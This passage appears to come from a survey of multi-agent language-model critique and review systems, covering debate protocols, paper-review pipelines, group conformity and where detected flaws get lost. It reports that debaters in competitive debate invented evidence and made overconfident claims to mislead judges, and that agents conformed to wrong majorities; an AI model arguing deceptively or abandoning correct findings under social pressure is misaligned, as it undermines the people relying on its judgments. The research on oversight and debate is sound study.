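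These results are impressive, but they are hard to compare with the credit memo results because of how Liu and colleagues calculated precision. If a system reported a real discrepancy that wasn't on the list, they counted it neither for nor against the system. They counted trivial discrepancies as false, using their own expertise and Gemini 3.1 to decide which ones were trivial. The filter removes trivial discrepancies, so its benefit depends on whether other readers would agree about which ones are trivial. The test also has no papers known to be free of discrepancies. The researchers didn't try the filter on a single agent's findings either, though it might have improved that agent's precision without a team.

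*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does include clean items. The system checks whether a model has correctly turned a business problem into equations and computer code. A conductor agent decides which of four specialists to call. One checks the goal, for example that the program minimises cost rather than maximising it, and the others check the variables, the constraints and the code. The conductor can ask a specialist to look again when a finding depends on another specialist's work. The system then merges and ranks the findings to produce a short list.

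The researchers compared the team with a single agent on 484 correct solutions, 1,266 with planted errors, and 6,292 written by models and labelled by experts. They report that the team raised fewer false alarms on the correct solutions, more often listed the right error first when there was one planted error, and detected more of the naturally occurring errors.

According to Liu's summary, the team passed 85% of the correct solutions and the single agent passed 48%. Without the final ranking stage, the team passed 64%, so more than half of the improvement depended on that stage. The rest could come from the specialists or from the other stages, because Li and colleagues didn't test a team without any of these stages. The single agent also wrongly flagged about half of the correct solutions, which left many false alarms for a filter to remove.

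### Complete systems for reviewing papers

Anyone choosing a tool to review a manuscript has to compare complete systems, which differ in much more than how they divide the work. Nguyen and colleagues tested three such systems and a single prompt on papers with planted errors. With the single prompt, a model reads the whole paper and lists every problem it finds.

One of the systems, OpenAIReview, comes from the Chicago Human+AI Lab, not from OpenAI. It reads a paper one passage at a time, each up to 8,000 characters long. With each passage, the model also sees the five before it, the two after it, and a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far. A separate call updates the summary after each passage. The system splits the text among calls, but each reviewing call looks for all kinds of error.

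Another system, called coarse, is closer to a team. One agent assesses the whole paper while others review its sections in parallel, with additional checks on proofs. An editing stage then removes duplicates and filters the comments.

The table shows the share of planted errors each arrangement found in 24 papers. The figures in brackets are the average number of comments per paper in a separate test on poorly received conference papers.

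| Model | Single prompt | 'coarse | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.8% (7.3) | not tested | 71.6% (22.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% (9.3) | not tested | 68.1% (14.6) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.0% (4.8) | 20.7% (19.3) | 55.8% (14.0) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31.4% (3.5) | 18.2% (15.8) | 45.4% (14.4) |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 31.4% (3.3) | 12.8% (7.3) | 52.6% (6.8) |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 14.7% (2.9) | 12.3% (5.7) | 33.0% (14.1) |

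OpenAIReview found more errors than the single prompt on every model, while coarse found fewer on all four models it ran on. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of system. GPT-5.5 with a single prompt found more errors than any of the four cheaper models with OpenAIReview.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that systems like OpenAIReview do better mainly because they write more comments, 19 per paper compared with 3.7 for a single prompt. But the 19 is for GPT-5.5 and the 3.7 is for DeepSeek. When both methods use GPT-5.5, the counts are about 22 and 7 on the poorly received papers. That is still about three times as many, so the number of comments could explain much of the gain over a single prompt.

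The number of comments can't explain why 'coarse did so badly. With DeepSeek, 'coarse wrote four times as many comments as the single prompt in the conference test, yet found fewer of the planted errors. With Grok, 'coarse and OpenAIReview wrote about the same number of comments, but OpenAIReview found four times as many errors. Nguyen and colleagues think 'coarse may score poorly because it selects the five to ten most important comments. That explanation fits the results with Grok and Gemini but not with DeepSeek and Qwen, where 'coarse wrote 15 or more comments.

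The counts are only a rough guide, because the conference papers are very different from the papers with planted errors, which contain a median of 46 each and so probably drew more comments from the systems. The comparison also treats the systems' editing stages differently. According to an appendix, the main results use OpenAIReview's comments from before its merging step, which removed 20% to 30% of them on two models. The comments from coarse had presumably already been through its filter.

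OpenAIReview's gains vary by type of error, which suggests that it does more than add comments. With GPT-5.5, it found 83% of the false claims and 85% of the errors about experiments, compared with 67% of each for the single prompt. For small changes to equations, it found 47% and the single prompt found 46%. Nguyen and colleagues credit the running summary, which helps the model compare passages that are far apart but adds little when the error is visible in one equation. On the mathematics papers, the single prompt did better, finding 79% of the errors to OpenAIReview's 62%, though there were only three such papers. Another benchmark, SPECS, sorts planted errors by the aspect of a review they concern instead of by type of error. Biswas and colleagues (2026) introduced it in their report on a trial of AI review at the AAAI-26 conference.

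The comparison does not include a single prompt with the same budget. In the conference test, OpenAIReview cost $177 with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, while the single prompt cost $27 on the same papers. The money for one OpenAIReview run would pay for six single-prompt runs. Three runs overtook the divided team in Liu's test, and six might close much of the 12-point gap here. Six runs would also produce more comments to check, and the test has no precision figures for either arrangement.

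## Does discussion between critics improve detection?

The agents in Liu's credit memo team never saw one another's verdicts. If they had, the agent responsible for sums could have told the agent that objected to a housing allowance why the figure was correct. But discussion could also have persuaded an agent to drop a correct finding. Researchers have tried several sets of instructions meant to help agents correct mistaken objections more often than they drop correct findings.

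### Three ways to run a discussion

Suppose two critics read the housing memo with the conflicting income limits.

In a competitive debate, the researcher tells one critic to argue that the memo contains an error and the other to argue that it doesn't, whatever they would have concluded alone. The critics exchange arguments for a few rounds. A judge, usually another model call, then reads the transcript and picks a side.

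In a consensus debate, each critic gives a verdict, reads the other's verdict and the reasons for it, and then revises its own. The critics repeat the exchange until they agree or run out of rounds.

In a collaborative debate, the critics also start with their own verdicts. If these match, the discussion ends. If they differ, each critic defends its verdict but is also told to look for evidence the other missed, accept the other's valid points, name a weakness in its own argument and state its confidence. A program checks whether each quotation appears in the source, and a judge makes the final decision.

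*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared all three and proposed the collaborative version. It used the three tasks of ReaLMistake, the benchmark of natural errors in model answers. The critics check whether a maths problem written by a model meets a list of requirements, whether a model's check of a claim against evidence is right, and whether a model has correctly judged a question to be answerable. The main results cover answers by GPT-4, about 62% of which contain an error.

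The researchers first calculated how much perfect cooperation could reduce errors. If a judge always chose the right answer whenever either model had given it, the pair would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than its better member, depending on the models and the task. This ceiling is generous because the verdict is yes or no, so one model must be right whenever the two disagree. Even a partner that tossed a coin would be right on about half of the better model's errors, which would count as a potential reduction of 50%.

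The actual debates scored far below the ceiling. This table gives the average F2, which weights detection rate above precision, for six pairings. When there is a judge, the first model in each pairing also plays that role.

| Pair | Stronger model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
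| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 81.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

Competitive debate did worse than the stronger model alone on every pair. A caption in the paper lists the loss as 14 to 45 points on four of the six pairs, but the full results imply 18 to 57 points on five of them. The competitive score also depended heavily on the judge. When GPT-4o-mini and Llama debated, it was 56 with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 80 with Llama. The collaborative score was about 86 with either judge.

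The consensus results were somewhat above the average of the two models on every pair, though Chen and colleagues describe them as close to it. Consensus debate beat both models when the two were about equally good, but it never beat the stronger model alone when the partner was weaker. Tests on other tasks also suggest that agreement is a poor sign of accuracy. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debate improved little on a majority vote of the agents' first answers but consistently made the agents more likely to agree on a wrong answer. Researchers who read 100 failed debates for *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) attributed 65 of them to agents reinforcing one another's mistakes.

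### Why a debate can tell the judge nothing

Chen and colleagues explain the results with game theory. Before the debate, the judge has both critics' first answers, and these imply some odds that the text contains an error. A new message should change the logarithm of those odds by

*l* = log [P(message, if there is an error) ÷ P(message, if there is none)].

A message has a high *l* if a critic would be much more likely to write it when the error is real than when it isn't. If the critic would write the same confident argument either way, the two probabilities are equal and *l* is 0. A debater whose only goal is to win has no reason to write anything else. One possible outcome is therefore a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the messages contain no information about the truth. An ideal judge would ignore them and make as many errors as without a debate.

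This worst-case result shows that competition can't guarantee an improvement. The researchers say it is compatible with other studies in which competitive debate helped. The result can't explain a loss of 57 points, because an ideal judge never does worse with a transcript than without one. The debaters must have misled a judge who was less than ideal, and the researchers did find more invented evidence and overconfident claims in the competitive transcripts than in the others.

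Consensus debate has a different problem in their model, which is that requiring agreement removes any point the critics still dispute, including points that would have changed the judge's decision. In the transcripts, the critics often just repeated each other's arguments.

The theory ranks collaborative debate first, consensus second and competition last. This ranking follows partly from the definitions, which use the worst equilibrium for competitive debate and the best for the other two. The theory also assumes that collaborative debaters try to give the judge new information. A prompt can tell a model to do this but can't ensure that it does.

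By contrast, the master's thesis *Social Reasoning in Machines* (Pecher, 2026) argues that debates between models give inconsistent results because researchers use similar models and encourage them to cooperate, which leaves weak arguments unchallenged. The thesis tests debate on questionnaires, so it doesn't show which instructions work better for finding flaws.

### Better detection or more flags?

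The F2 scores are weak evidence that discussion helps. Since 62% of the answers contain an error, a program that flagged every answer would get an F2 of about 89, higher than any debate in the table.

The published F1 and F2 scores let us calculate how many answers each arrangement flagged. These are the counts for GPT-4o-mini and Llama, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, on two of the tasks. Each task has 87 flawed answers and 53 correct ones.

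| Arrangement | Maths problems: flawed, correct flagged | Answerability: flawed, correct flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 85, 44 | 68, 39 |
| Llama alone | 86, 44 | 62, 33 |
| Competitive debate | 56, 28 | 32, 12 |
| Consensus debate | 86, 48 | 74, 39 |
| Collaborative debate | 87, 48 | 78, 42 |

On the maths problems, collaborative debate caught every flawed answer but also flagged 48 of the 53 correct ones. That was one more detection and four more false alarms than Llama alone. Debate did better on answerability, with ten more detections than GPT-4o-mini alone and only three more false alarms.

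Balanced accuracy, which weights both kinds of error equally, is between 0.52 and 0.58 for every entry in the table. Flagging at random would give 0.50. By this measure, Llama alone does best on the maths problems and competitive debate does best on answerability. Debate's low F2 on answerability comes largely from flagging fewer answers. These differences are small and the counts come from a single run, but the counts still show that the protocols differ mainly in how readily they flag an answer.

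The researchers also checked whether the gain from collaborative debate was due to luck or extra computation. Over ten runs with GPT-4o-mini and Llama, collaborative debate beat the stronger model by 2.6 or 2.1 F2 points, depending on which model judged. GPT-4o-mini paired with Mistral Small scored 1.5 points below GPT-4o-mini alone. Collaborative debate beat consensus debate by 0.6 to 2.6 points on the four pairs in this test.

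To control for budget, they repeated a single model's review and took a majority vote. Collaborative debate used about 14,700 tokens per answer, enough for 14 such reviews, and still scored higher. It also beat a vote by both models, which levelled off at an F2 of about 82 even with 28 calls. The budgets are fair, but majority voting is a weak baseline for F2 because it discards objections that only a few runs raise. Chen and colleagues don't report results for flagging an answer whenever either model objects, which is the obvious comparison when missed errors matter most.

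Collaboration also needs different models. When GPT-4o-mini debated a copy of itself, collaborative debate scored 80.9, slightly below the 82.2 it scored alone. The special prompt instructions seem to matter less. Without the quotation checks, confidence statements and self-criticism, the score with Llama as judge fell from 86.2 to 85.6, which is about level with consensus debate in the main results. (The paper's discussion of this test cites a much lower consensus score, 75.4.)

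### A critic that checks a list

Debate had a much larger effect in a test by researchers at Meta. In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026) took 100 tables of public data with planted errors, such as typos and missing values, and asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list the faulty cells. In the debate, a second agent running the same model checked the list against the table and replied with evidence. The first agent then revised the list, and the debate could last up to three rounds.

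| Arrangement | Detection rate | Precision | F1 | Tokens per table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 17.2% | 27.9% | 19.1% | 4,539 |
| Majority vote of five calls | 15.8% | 26.8% | 17.6% | 12,519 |
| Debate | 44.1% | 68.5% | 46.5% | 28,558 |

Detection rate and precision both more than doubled, so the agents weren't just flagging more cells. Debate had the higher F1 on 80 of the tables and the lower F1 on 11. Debate used about six times as many tokens as one call.

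Repeating the task and keeping the most common answers didn't produce the same gain, but this majority vote used less than half of the debate's tokens. Parmar and colleagues credit the critic with removing false complaints. That would explain the higher precision but not the higher detection rate, since removing cells from a list can't catch a missed error. The first agent must have added faulty cells to its list while revising. It might have found some of them by rereading the table, and a silent group with the same number of turns would show how many.

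Other models gained less. F1 rose by about 7 points for both Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared to gain 31 points, but on 87 of the 100 tables, its single-call answer was in a format the program couldn't read. With stricter formatting instructions, the single call reached an F1 of 37.4%, and the gain from debate shrank to 1.4 points. A low single-call score can therefore result from formatting errors rather than missed flaws.

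### Why the two studies disagree

Before discussion, the models in the two studies caught very different shares of the flaws. In the maths task, GPT-4o-mini flagged 85 of the 87 flawed answers, which left only two for discussion to recover. Claude missed 83% of the faulty table cells, and most of the cells it flagged were correct. On another set of 50 questions about errors in tables, debate raised Claude's score from 82% to 84%, with a 95% interval for the change of -12 to +16 points.

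Parmar and colleagues express this as a rule. Let *g* be the share of items that the first agent gets right, *c* the share that the critic judges correctly, and *r* the chance that the first agent fixes an error once the critic has caught it. If the first agent always follows the critic, debate helps when

(1 − *g*) × *c* × *r* > *g* × (1 − *c*).

The left side is the share of items the critic corrects, and the right side is the share it makes wrong. For a yes-or-no verdict, a caught error is easy to fix, so *r* is about 1 and the rule reduces to *c* > *g*. Suppose the critic is right 70% of the time. If the first agent is right on 30% of the items, the critic corrects 49% of all items and makes 9% wrong. If the first agent is right on 80%, the same critic corrects 14% and makes 24% wrong.

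The rule is useful for thinking about when to add a critic, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. When the researchers tested it on the tables, they used the debate's 68.5% precision as the critic's accuracy, so the prediction already included the result they wanted to predict.

The critic's role also differs. In competitive debate, one critic has to defend the wrong answer, while the critic in the table test has no assigned side and can check each cell separately against the data. The researchers tried several critic prompts, and all of them raised F1 on the tables, by 12 to 27 points. The best one described the critic as a collaborator, which supports the case for collaborative instructions.

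Evidence mattered more when the agents had to write instructions for cleaning a data table. Claude accepted about 95% of the critic's points, and about half of the steps it added during the debate addressed no real problem in the data. On 84 tasks, a critic that only wrote comments lowered the share of valid steps by 7 points. The researchers then let the critic run code on the data and told the first agent to accept only objections that cited specific evidence. With both changes, the debate beat the single agent by 5.3 points.

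### A second round with the author

A critic can also talk to a text's author. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song tested this on the same Korean texts as the other studies. After one review, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote questions about the text, and a separate session of Claude answered them as the author. A new reviewer session then received the text, questions and answers, and looked for more errors. Song compared this with a second review that included only the questions and a fresh one that included neither.

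The next table shows the combined findings from both rounds. Song counts repeated detections as wrong. The last two columns show the scores recalculated from the average counts without those repeats.

| Review | Detection rate | F1, as published | Precision without repeats | F1 without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 52.9% | 0.376 | 34% | 0.41 |
| Second round with questions | 59.1% | 0.293 | 24% | 0.35 |
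| Second round with questions and answers | 60.7% | 0.303 | 26% | 0.37 |
| Fresh second review | 62.0% | 0.263 | 24% | 0.35 |

Repeats explain only part of the fall in F1. Removing them from the fresh second review cuts the loss from 0.11 to about 0.06. The second round with answers found new planted errors in only half the texts and added, on average, about nine unmatched complaints for each new detection.

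Song concludes that one round is best, which follows if precision and detection matter equally. On F2, which gives detection more weight, all four arrangements score between 0.46 and 0.48 with repeats removed, so an editor who worries more about missed errors has no clear reason to prefer one round.

The conversation itself did not help the critics catch more errors. They caught slightly fewer in the second round with answers than in the fresh review, although they also made fewer unmatched complaints (8.5 per text instead of 9.7). Song ran the fresh review only once per text, so this comparison is less certain.

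The answers could also distract the reviewer. In an early trial, Song's prompt asked the reviewer to check whether the author's answers were correct, and in one case three of the four new findings criticised the answers instead of the text. Song then told the reviewer to use the answers just for reference, but unmatched complaints fell only from 11.4 to 10.5 per text. Song recommends using any extra calls for separate reviews. Keeping only the findings that appeared in at least two of three separate reviews gave an F1 of 0.393, the highest in the study.

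### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed competitive debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A human judge may be unable to find a flaw in an answer but able to recognise it when a debater points it out.

Much of the early support for debate comes from tests in which the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that Khan and colleagues (2024) found debate more helpful in this setting than *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. The advantage was smaller when the judge could also read the passage. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weaker judges on mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller gains. Some of the benefit in the early tests may therefore have come from debaters quoting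 text the judge hadn't seen. That benefit may not carry over to policy memos, which the judge can usually read in full.

People may benefit more than models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one arguing for a true statement about a little-known technology and the other for a false one. Before the debate, 41.3% of the human judges chose the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. Consultancy produced no improvement. The judges' final accuracy was only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, but the researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

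Elasky and colleagues tested a setup closer to critique. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic, running the same model, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's F1, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models. With the critic, judges in those pairs accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones. The other two pairs showed no clear change.

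The critic helped on the pairs where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. With only five pairs, this explanation is plausible but not established. When the researchers removed the rebuttals, so that the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first response, the judge did about as well as with the full debate. Most of the benefit came from one independent critique, and letting the two sides answer each other added nothing measurable.

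## Where does a group lose a flaw that one member noticed?

When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates, the judge did about as well as before. A result like this could mean either that the critics had nothing useful to add or that they said something useful that had no effect. A final detection rate is ambiguous in the same way, because it counts a flaw that nobody saw the same as one that a critic saw and the group later dropped. Researchers can tell these cases apart by tracing each planted flaw through the discussion.

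### Five stages

Suppose three critics discuss the housing memo with the conflicting income limits. The flaw has to pass through five stages before anyone fixes it, and each stage needs its own record:

| Stage | In the housing memo | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed privately | One critic lists the conflict in its own notes | Each critic's full list, written before it reads any message |
| Stated to the group | That critic mentions the conflict in a message | Every message, with its sender, its readers and the round |
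| Accepted by others | Another critic agrees that the limits conflict | Each critic's private verdict on every finding, after every round |
| Kept in the final report | The report to the council includes the conflict | The report, and anything removed while merging or editing |
| Corrected in the text | The housing office changes 35,000 back to 30,000 | The memo before and after revision |

Here are invented results for two groups that each review texts with 100 planted flaws. Each percentage is the share of flaws from the previous stage that survive.

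| Stage | Group A | Survival | Group B | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed privately | 70 | 70% | 35 | 35% |
| Stated to the group | 60 | 86% | 34 | 97% |
| Accepted by others | 48 | 80% | 33 | 97% |
| Kept in the final report | 42 | 88% | 32 | 97% |
| Corrected in the text | 30 | 71% | 30 | 94% |

Both groups end with 30 corrected flaws, but group B needs critics that notice more, while group A loses 40 of the 70 flaws its members notice. If a better critic raised the number noticed in group A from 70 to 80 and the same share survived each later stage, the group would correct about 4 more flaws. If the group instead stated and accepted everything its members noticed, it would correct about 14 more.

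A discussing group's detection rate is normally the figure in the fourth row, which is 42% for group A. The first row shows what the same critics would have caught by pooling their private lists, so this group lost 28 detections through discussion. The loss could still be worthwhile if discussion also removed many false complaints, so researchers should trace those through the same stages.

Some flaws first enter the trace during discussion. For example, a message about paragraph 4 might prompt another critic to check paragraph 5 and find a wrong total. If 8 of the 48 accepted flaws came up this way, only 40 of the 60 on the critics' private lists survived, and comparing 48 with 60 understates the loss. The matcher also has to apply the same standard at every stage. If it counts a private note to "check the income rules" as noticing the flaw but doesn't count the same words in the report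 as reporting it, the trace will show a loss that never happened.

The first stage is the hardest to measure because nobody can directly observe what a model notices. The model may recognise a conflict but leave it out of its notes, or write down both income limits without registering that they differ. The researcher could ask a copy of the critic whether paragraphs 2 and 4 agree, but that question points to the flaw, so a correct answer would show only that the model can recognise the conflict when prompted.

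### Facts that only one member knows

Psychologists have studied the loss between the first two stages in human groups. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight positive attributes, the other two had four each, and all three had four negative ones.

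In 18 groups, every member read the complete profiles, and 83% of these groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each member read all of A's negative attributes but only two of the positive ones, a different two for each member. Each group still had all the information between its members, and the researchers had warned them that their descriptions might differ. Only seven of these groups (18%) chose A, and all seven started with at least two members who preferred A.

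Stasser and Titus offer two explanations. People tend to mention facts that support the candidate they already prefer, and a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. Suppose each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know. A fact that only one member knows then comes up 30% of the time, while a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴).

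According to *Consilience* (2026), a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) found that groups discussed common information much more than unique information, and were less likely to find the right solution when the facts were split among members. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) describes an experiment in which groups of three also talked more about facts all members knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

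Critics that all read the same memo are in a better position than these groups, because each can look at paragraph 4 once somebody mentions it. But as in those groups, a flaw that only one critic noticed has one chance to come up, compared with three for a flaw that three critics noticed, and the flaws only one critic notices are the reason to have more than one. Dividing the memo among critics can be closer to the experiment. If one critic reads only paragraph 2 and another reads only paragraph 4, neither can see the contradiction unless one of them mentions an income limit that looks normal.

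Language models also fail to share information in groups. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave 15 models 65 decision tasks of this kind. When the facts were divided among a group's members, the group chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts.

To find the stage at which the groups failed, the researchers made each agent on 18 of the tasks disclose everything it knew in its first message. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, so the agents could use the facts but hadn't stated them. Only telling them to share everything helped less, raising accuracy from 23% to 47% on three of the tasks. A short procedure worked much better. In each of two rounds, every agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option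 might be wrong, and each agent summarised the strongest evidence before voting. GPT-4.1 groups then reached 80% on the 18 tasks.

These rates describe unusually hard cases, since Li and colleagues kept most tasks only if GPT-4.1 agents nearly always failed them without pooling their facts. Still, a designer can easily copy the remedy by requiring every critic to post its full private list before the discussion starts. This should prevent most losses at the second stage, though the group will also see every critic's false complaints.

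### Minds that change on reading

After a critic states a flaw, the others may accept it, or they may talk the critic out of it. Batra and colleagues studied such changes of mind in *Who Convinced Whom?*, using 2,400 questions rather than planted flaws. The questions cover knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and requests that a model may need to refuse. Three copies of the same small model answered each question separately, then read one another's responses and answered again, for three rounds. In a control condition called reflection, the copies took the same number of turns but saw only their own earlier responses, like the silent group described earlier.

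To find out when an agent settled on a new answer, the researchers took the turns in which it changed its answer to a question with fixed options. They cut off its response before the first word of reasoning, forced it to choose an option, and checked whether that choice matched the answer in its full response.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answers already fixed before any reasoning, debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
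| Changed answers already fixed before any reasoning, reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |
| Rise in unanimous wrong answers, debate over reflection | 3.1 points | 7.4 points | 3.6 points |

On Qwen, about two-thirds of the changes in debate were predictable as soon as the agent had read its peers, so the reasoning it then wrote probably justified a decision more often than it led to one. Replacing that reasoning with neutral filler text left the gap between debate and reflection about as large, so the delay alone doesn't explain the result. Inserting reasoning about a different question had an effect that is harder to interpret. It shrank the gap to 4.6 points, mostly because the reflection figure rose to 48%.

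When the researchers showed Qwen only its peers' reasoning, its preference moved towards the peers' answer about twice as far as when they showed it only the answers. So the agents weren't simply copying answers. An agent may be persuaded by an argument while reading it, before writing anything.

A critic's written explanation in a trace for accepting a finding is therefore weak evidence of what convinced it. The written verdict can be misleading too. On public-policy questions and moral trade-offs, Qwen's preferred answer, as measured by its option probabilities, changed 15 to 20 percentage points more often than its written answer. A log of messages would miss some of these changes.

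An agent's judgment of a message also depends on how the author is described. When the researchers relabelled a peer's response as the agent's own earlier response, without changing a word, the odds that the agent preferred that response's answer to its own rose by a factor of about 2 to 4, depending on the model. Moving the text to a different place in the prompt changed the odds by about 3% at most. Agents gave more weight to a peer with a good track record than to one with a prestigious job. The log should therefore include the exact prompt each critic received, with any names, roles or descriptions attached to the messages.

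### Three votes that count as one

Debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point on Qwen and Gemma, while the gain on Llama was smaller and uncertain. The increase in unanimous wrong answers over reflection was larger, as the last row of the table shows. On Llama, 19.2% of questions had a unanimous wrong answer after debate, compared with 11.8% after reflection.

An early majority was hard to overturn. When most of the first answers were wrong, debate ended with all three agents giving that same wrong answer 76% of the time on both Qwen and Llama. With reflection, this happened 54% of the time on Qwen and 43% on Llama. These figures include groups where no agent started out right, so they don't measure how often a lone correct agent gives in. Among groups that began with a two-to-one split and became unanimous, the original majority won 73% to 83% of the time. Similarly, when three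 of the four students choosing a president initially preferred the same candidate, that candidate won in 24 of 25 groups.

Batra and colleagues summarise the loss of independence as an *effective number of independent voters*. For three agents it is

3 ÷ (1 + 2*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the agents' errors, as in the formula used earlier for panels of judges. Suppose three agents each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, *ρ* is 0 and the formula gives 3 voters. A majority vote is then wrong on about 10% of questions, half as often as a single agent. If they always err together, *ρ* is 1 and the formula gives 1 voter. The vote is wrong on 20% of questions, so asking three agents was no better than asking one. A correlation of 0.5 gives 1.5 voters.

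The researchers ran 600 of the questions for twelve rounds. On those where the agents initially disagreed, three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection. By the formula, the correlations were at least 0.90 after debate and no more than 0.38 after reflection.

A low number means that the second and third votes add almost no evidence to the first. It doesn't mean that the group is wrong, because agents that all adopt the right answer also become highly correlated. If the council reads in a report on the housing memo that all three critics found the income rules consistent, it should give this about as much weight as one critic's opinion. The critics' verdicts from before the discussion are better evidence of how many reached that view on their own.

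All three models are small, each group consisted of copies of one model, and the agents chose from fixed answers. In an open review, a critic has to find the flaw before anyone can argue about it, so these percentages may not apply there.

A designer can restore some independence by bringing in a critic that hasn't followed the discussion. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system that attempts open mathematical problems. On one problem, a critic with a memory of earlier rounds accepted unfinished versions of the proof seven times, while a fresh critic rejected all of them. Human referees also judged the proof incomplete. But a critic can also be too strict. On another problem, the system's critic rejected the solution at every stage, although the referees considered it correct apart from minor revisions.

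### Recorded but left out of the report

A single critic can also lose a flaw when it turns its notes into a report. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) built an agent that reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims, questions and notes. It gives each claim a status, such as supported or weak, and updates that status as it reads. Every strength and weakness in the final review must cite entries in the log, so comparing the two shows which flaws the agent recorded but didn't report.

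The agent reviewed 115 of the papers in which Dycke and Gurevych had planted logical errors. Its final reviews mentioned 27% of the errors. The next best system in the comparison, which used a far larger model, found 21%.

Fang and colleagues then examined 150 of the misses, 50 for each of three kinds of error. When the error was in a paper's conclusion, the inconsistency appeared in the log in 44% of the misses. In one example, the agent marked a claim as weak because the conclusion overstated the results, but in its review it criticized only missing comparisons and too few tests of the method's components.

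The published rates give a rough estimate of where these conclusion errors were lost. The reviews included 27% of the errors and missed 73%. If 44% of the missed errors were in the log, the agent recorded but did not report about 32% of all the errors. It therefore recorded about 59% in total and reported fewer than half of those. The estimate rests on only 22 logged misses, and the 150 cases come from 115 papers, so some papers must appear more than once.

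For the other two kinds of error, losses occur at the first stage. In about half of the missed errors in results, the agent hadn't compared an altered value with the corresponding table or figure. Among the missed errors in findings, the hardest were 12 claims that reversed cause and effect. The agent mentioned only three of them, all vaguely. Choosing log entries more carefully would recover some of the conclusion errors but few of the errors in results or findings.

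Copying the whole log into the review wouldn't be a good solution either. Two experts checked 172 log entries cited in reviews and found that 13% misrepresented the paper, for example by taking a number from the wrong row of a table. Nobody checked the entries that the agent left out, and those may be even less reliable.

### Correct critiques that change nothing

A flaw in the final report still does harm until somebody corrects the text. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this correction step on 4,181 competition math problems. The errors were the models' own, not planted. All the agents ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

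The study compared two arrangements. In the pipeline, a planner breaks the problem down, an executor writes an answer, and a reviewer either approves the answer or sends it back with comments. In the group discussion, three agents work on a shared answer and submit it only when all three approve.

| | Pipeline | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that point to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
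| Useful critiques after which the answer changes | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Repair rate after critique | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers left alone after a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's reviewer was more precise, but the executor usually kept its answer even when the critique was right. Judging only the reviewer's warnings would favor the pipeline, although it solved fewer problems than the discussion. The discussion used about 50% more tokens. Precision doesn't measure how many errors each arrangement failed to notice, so these results don't show how many flaws were lost at that first stage.

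Some of the difference in the second row comes from the rules. In the discussion, one agent can block an answer by refusing to approve it, while the pipeline's executor can read a comment and carry on. The rules don't explain everything, though. The discussion changed answers more often, and if the second and third rows count the same critiques, its changes were also more likely to be repairs (about 31%, compared with 15% in the pipeline). But its readiness to change answers also led the agents to give up a correct one after 29% of false alarms, compared with 8% in the pipeline.

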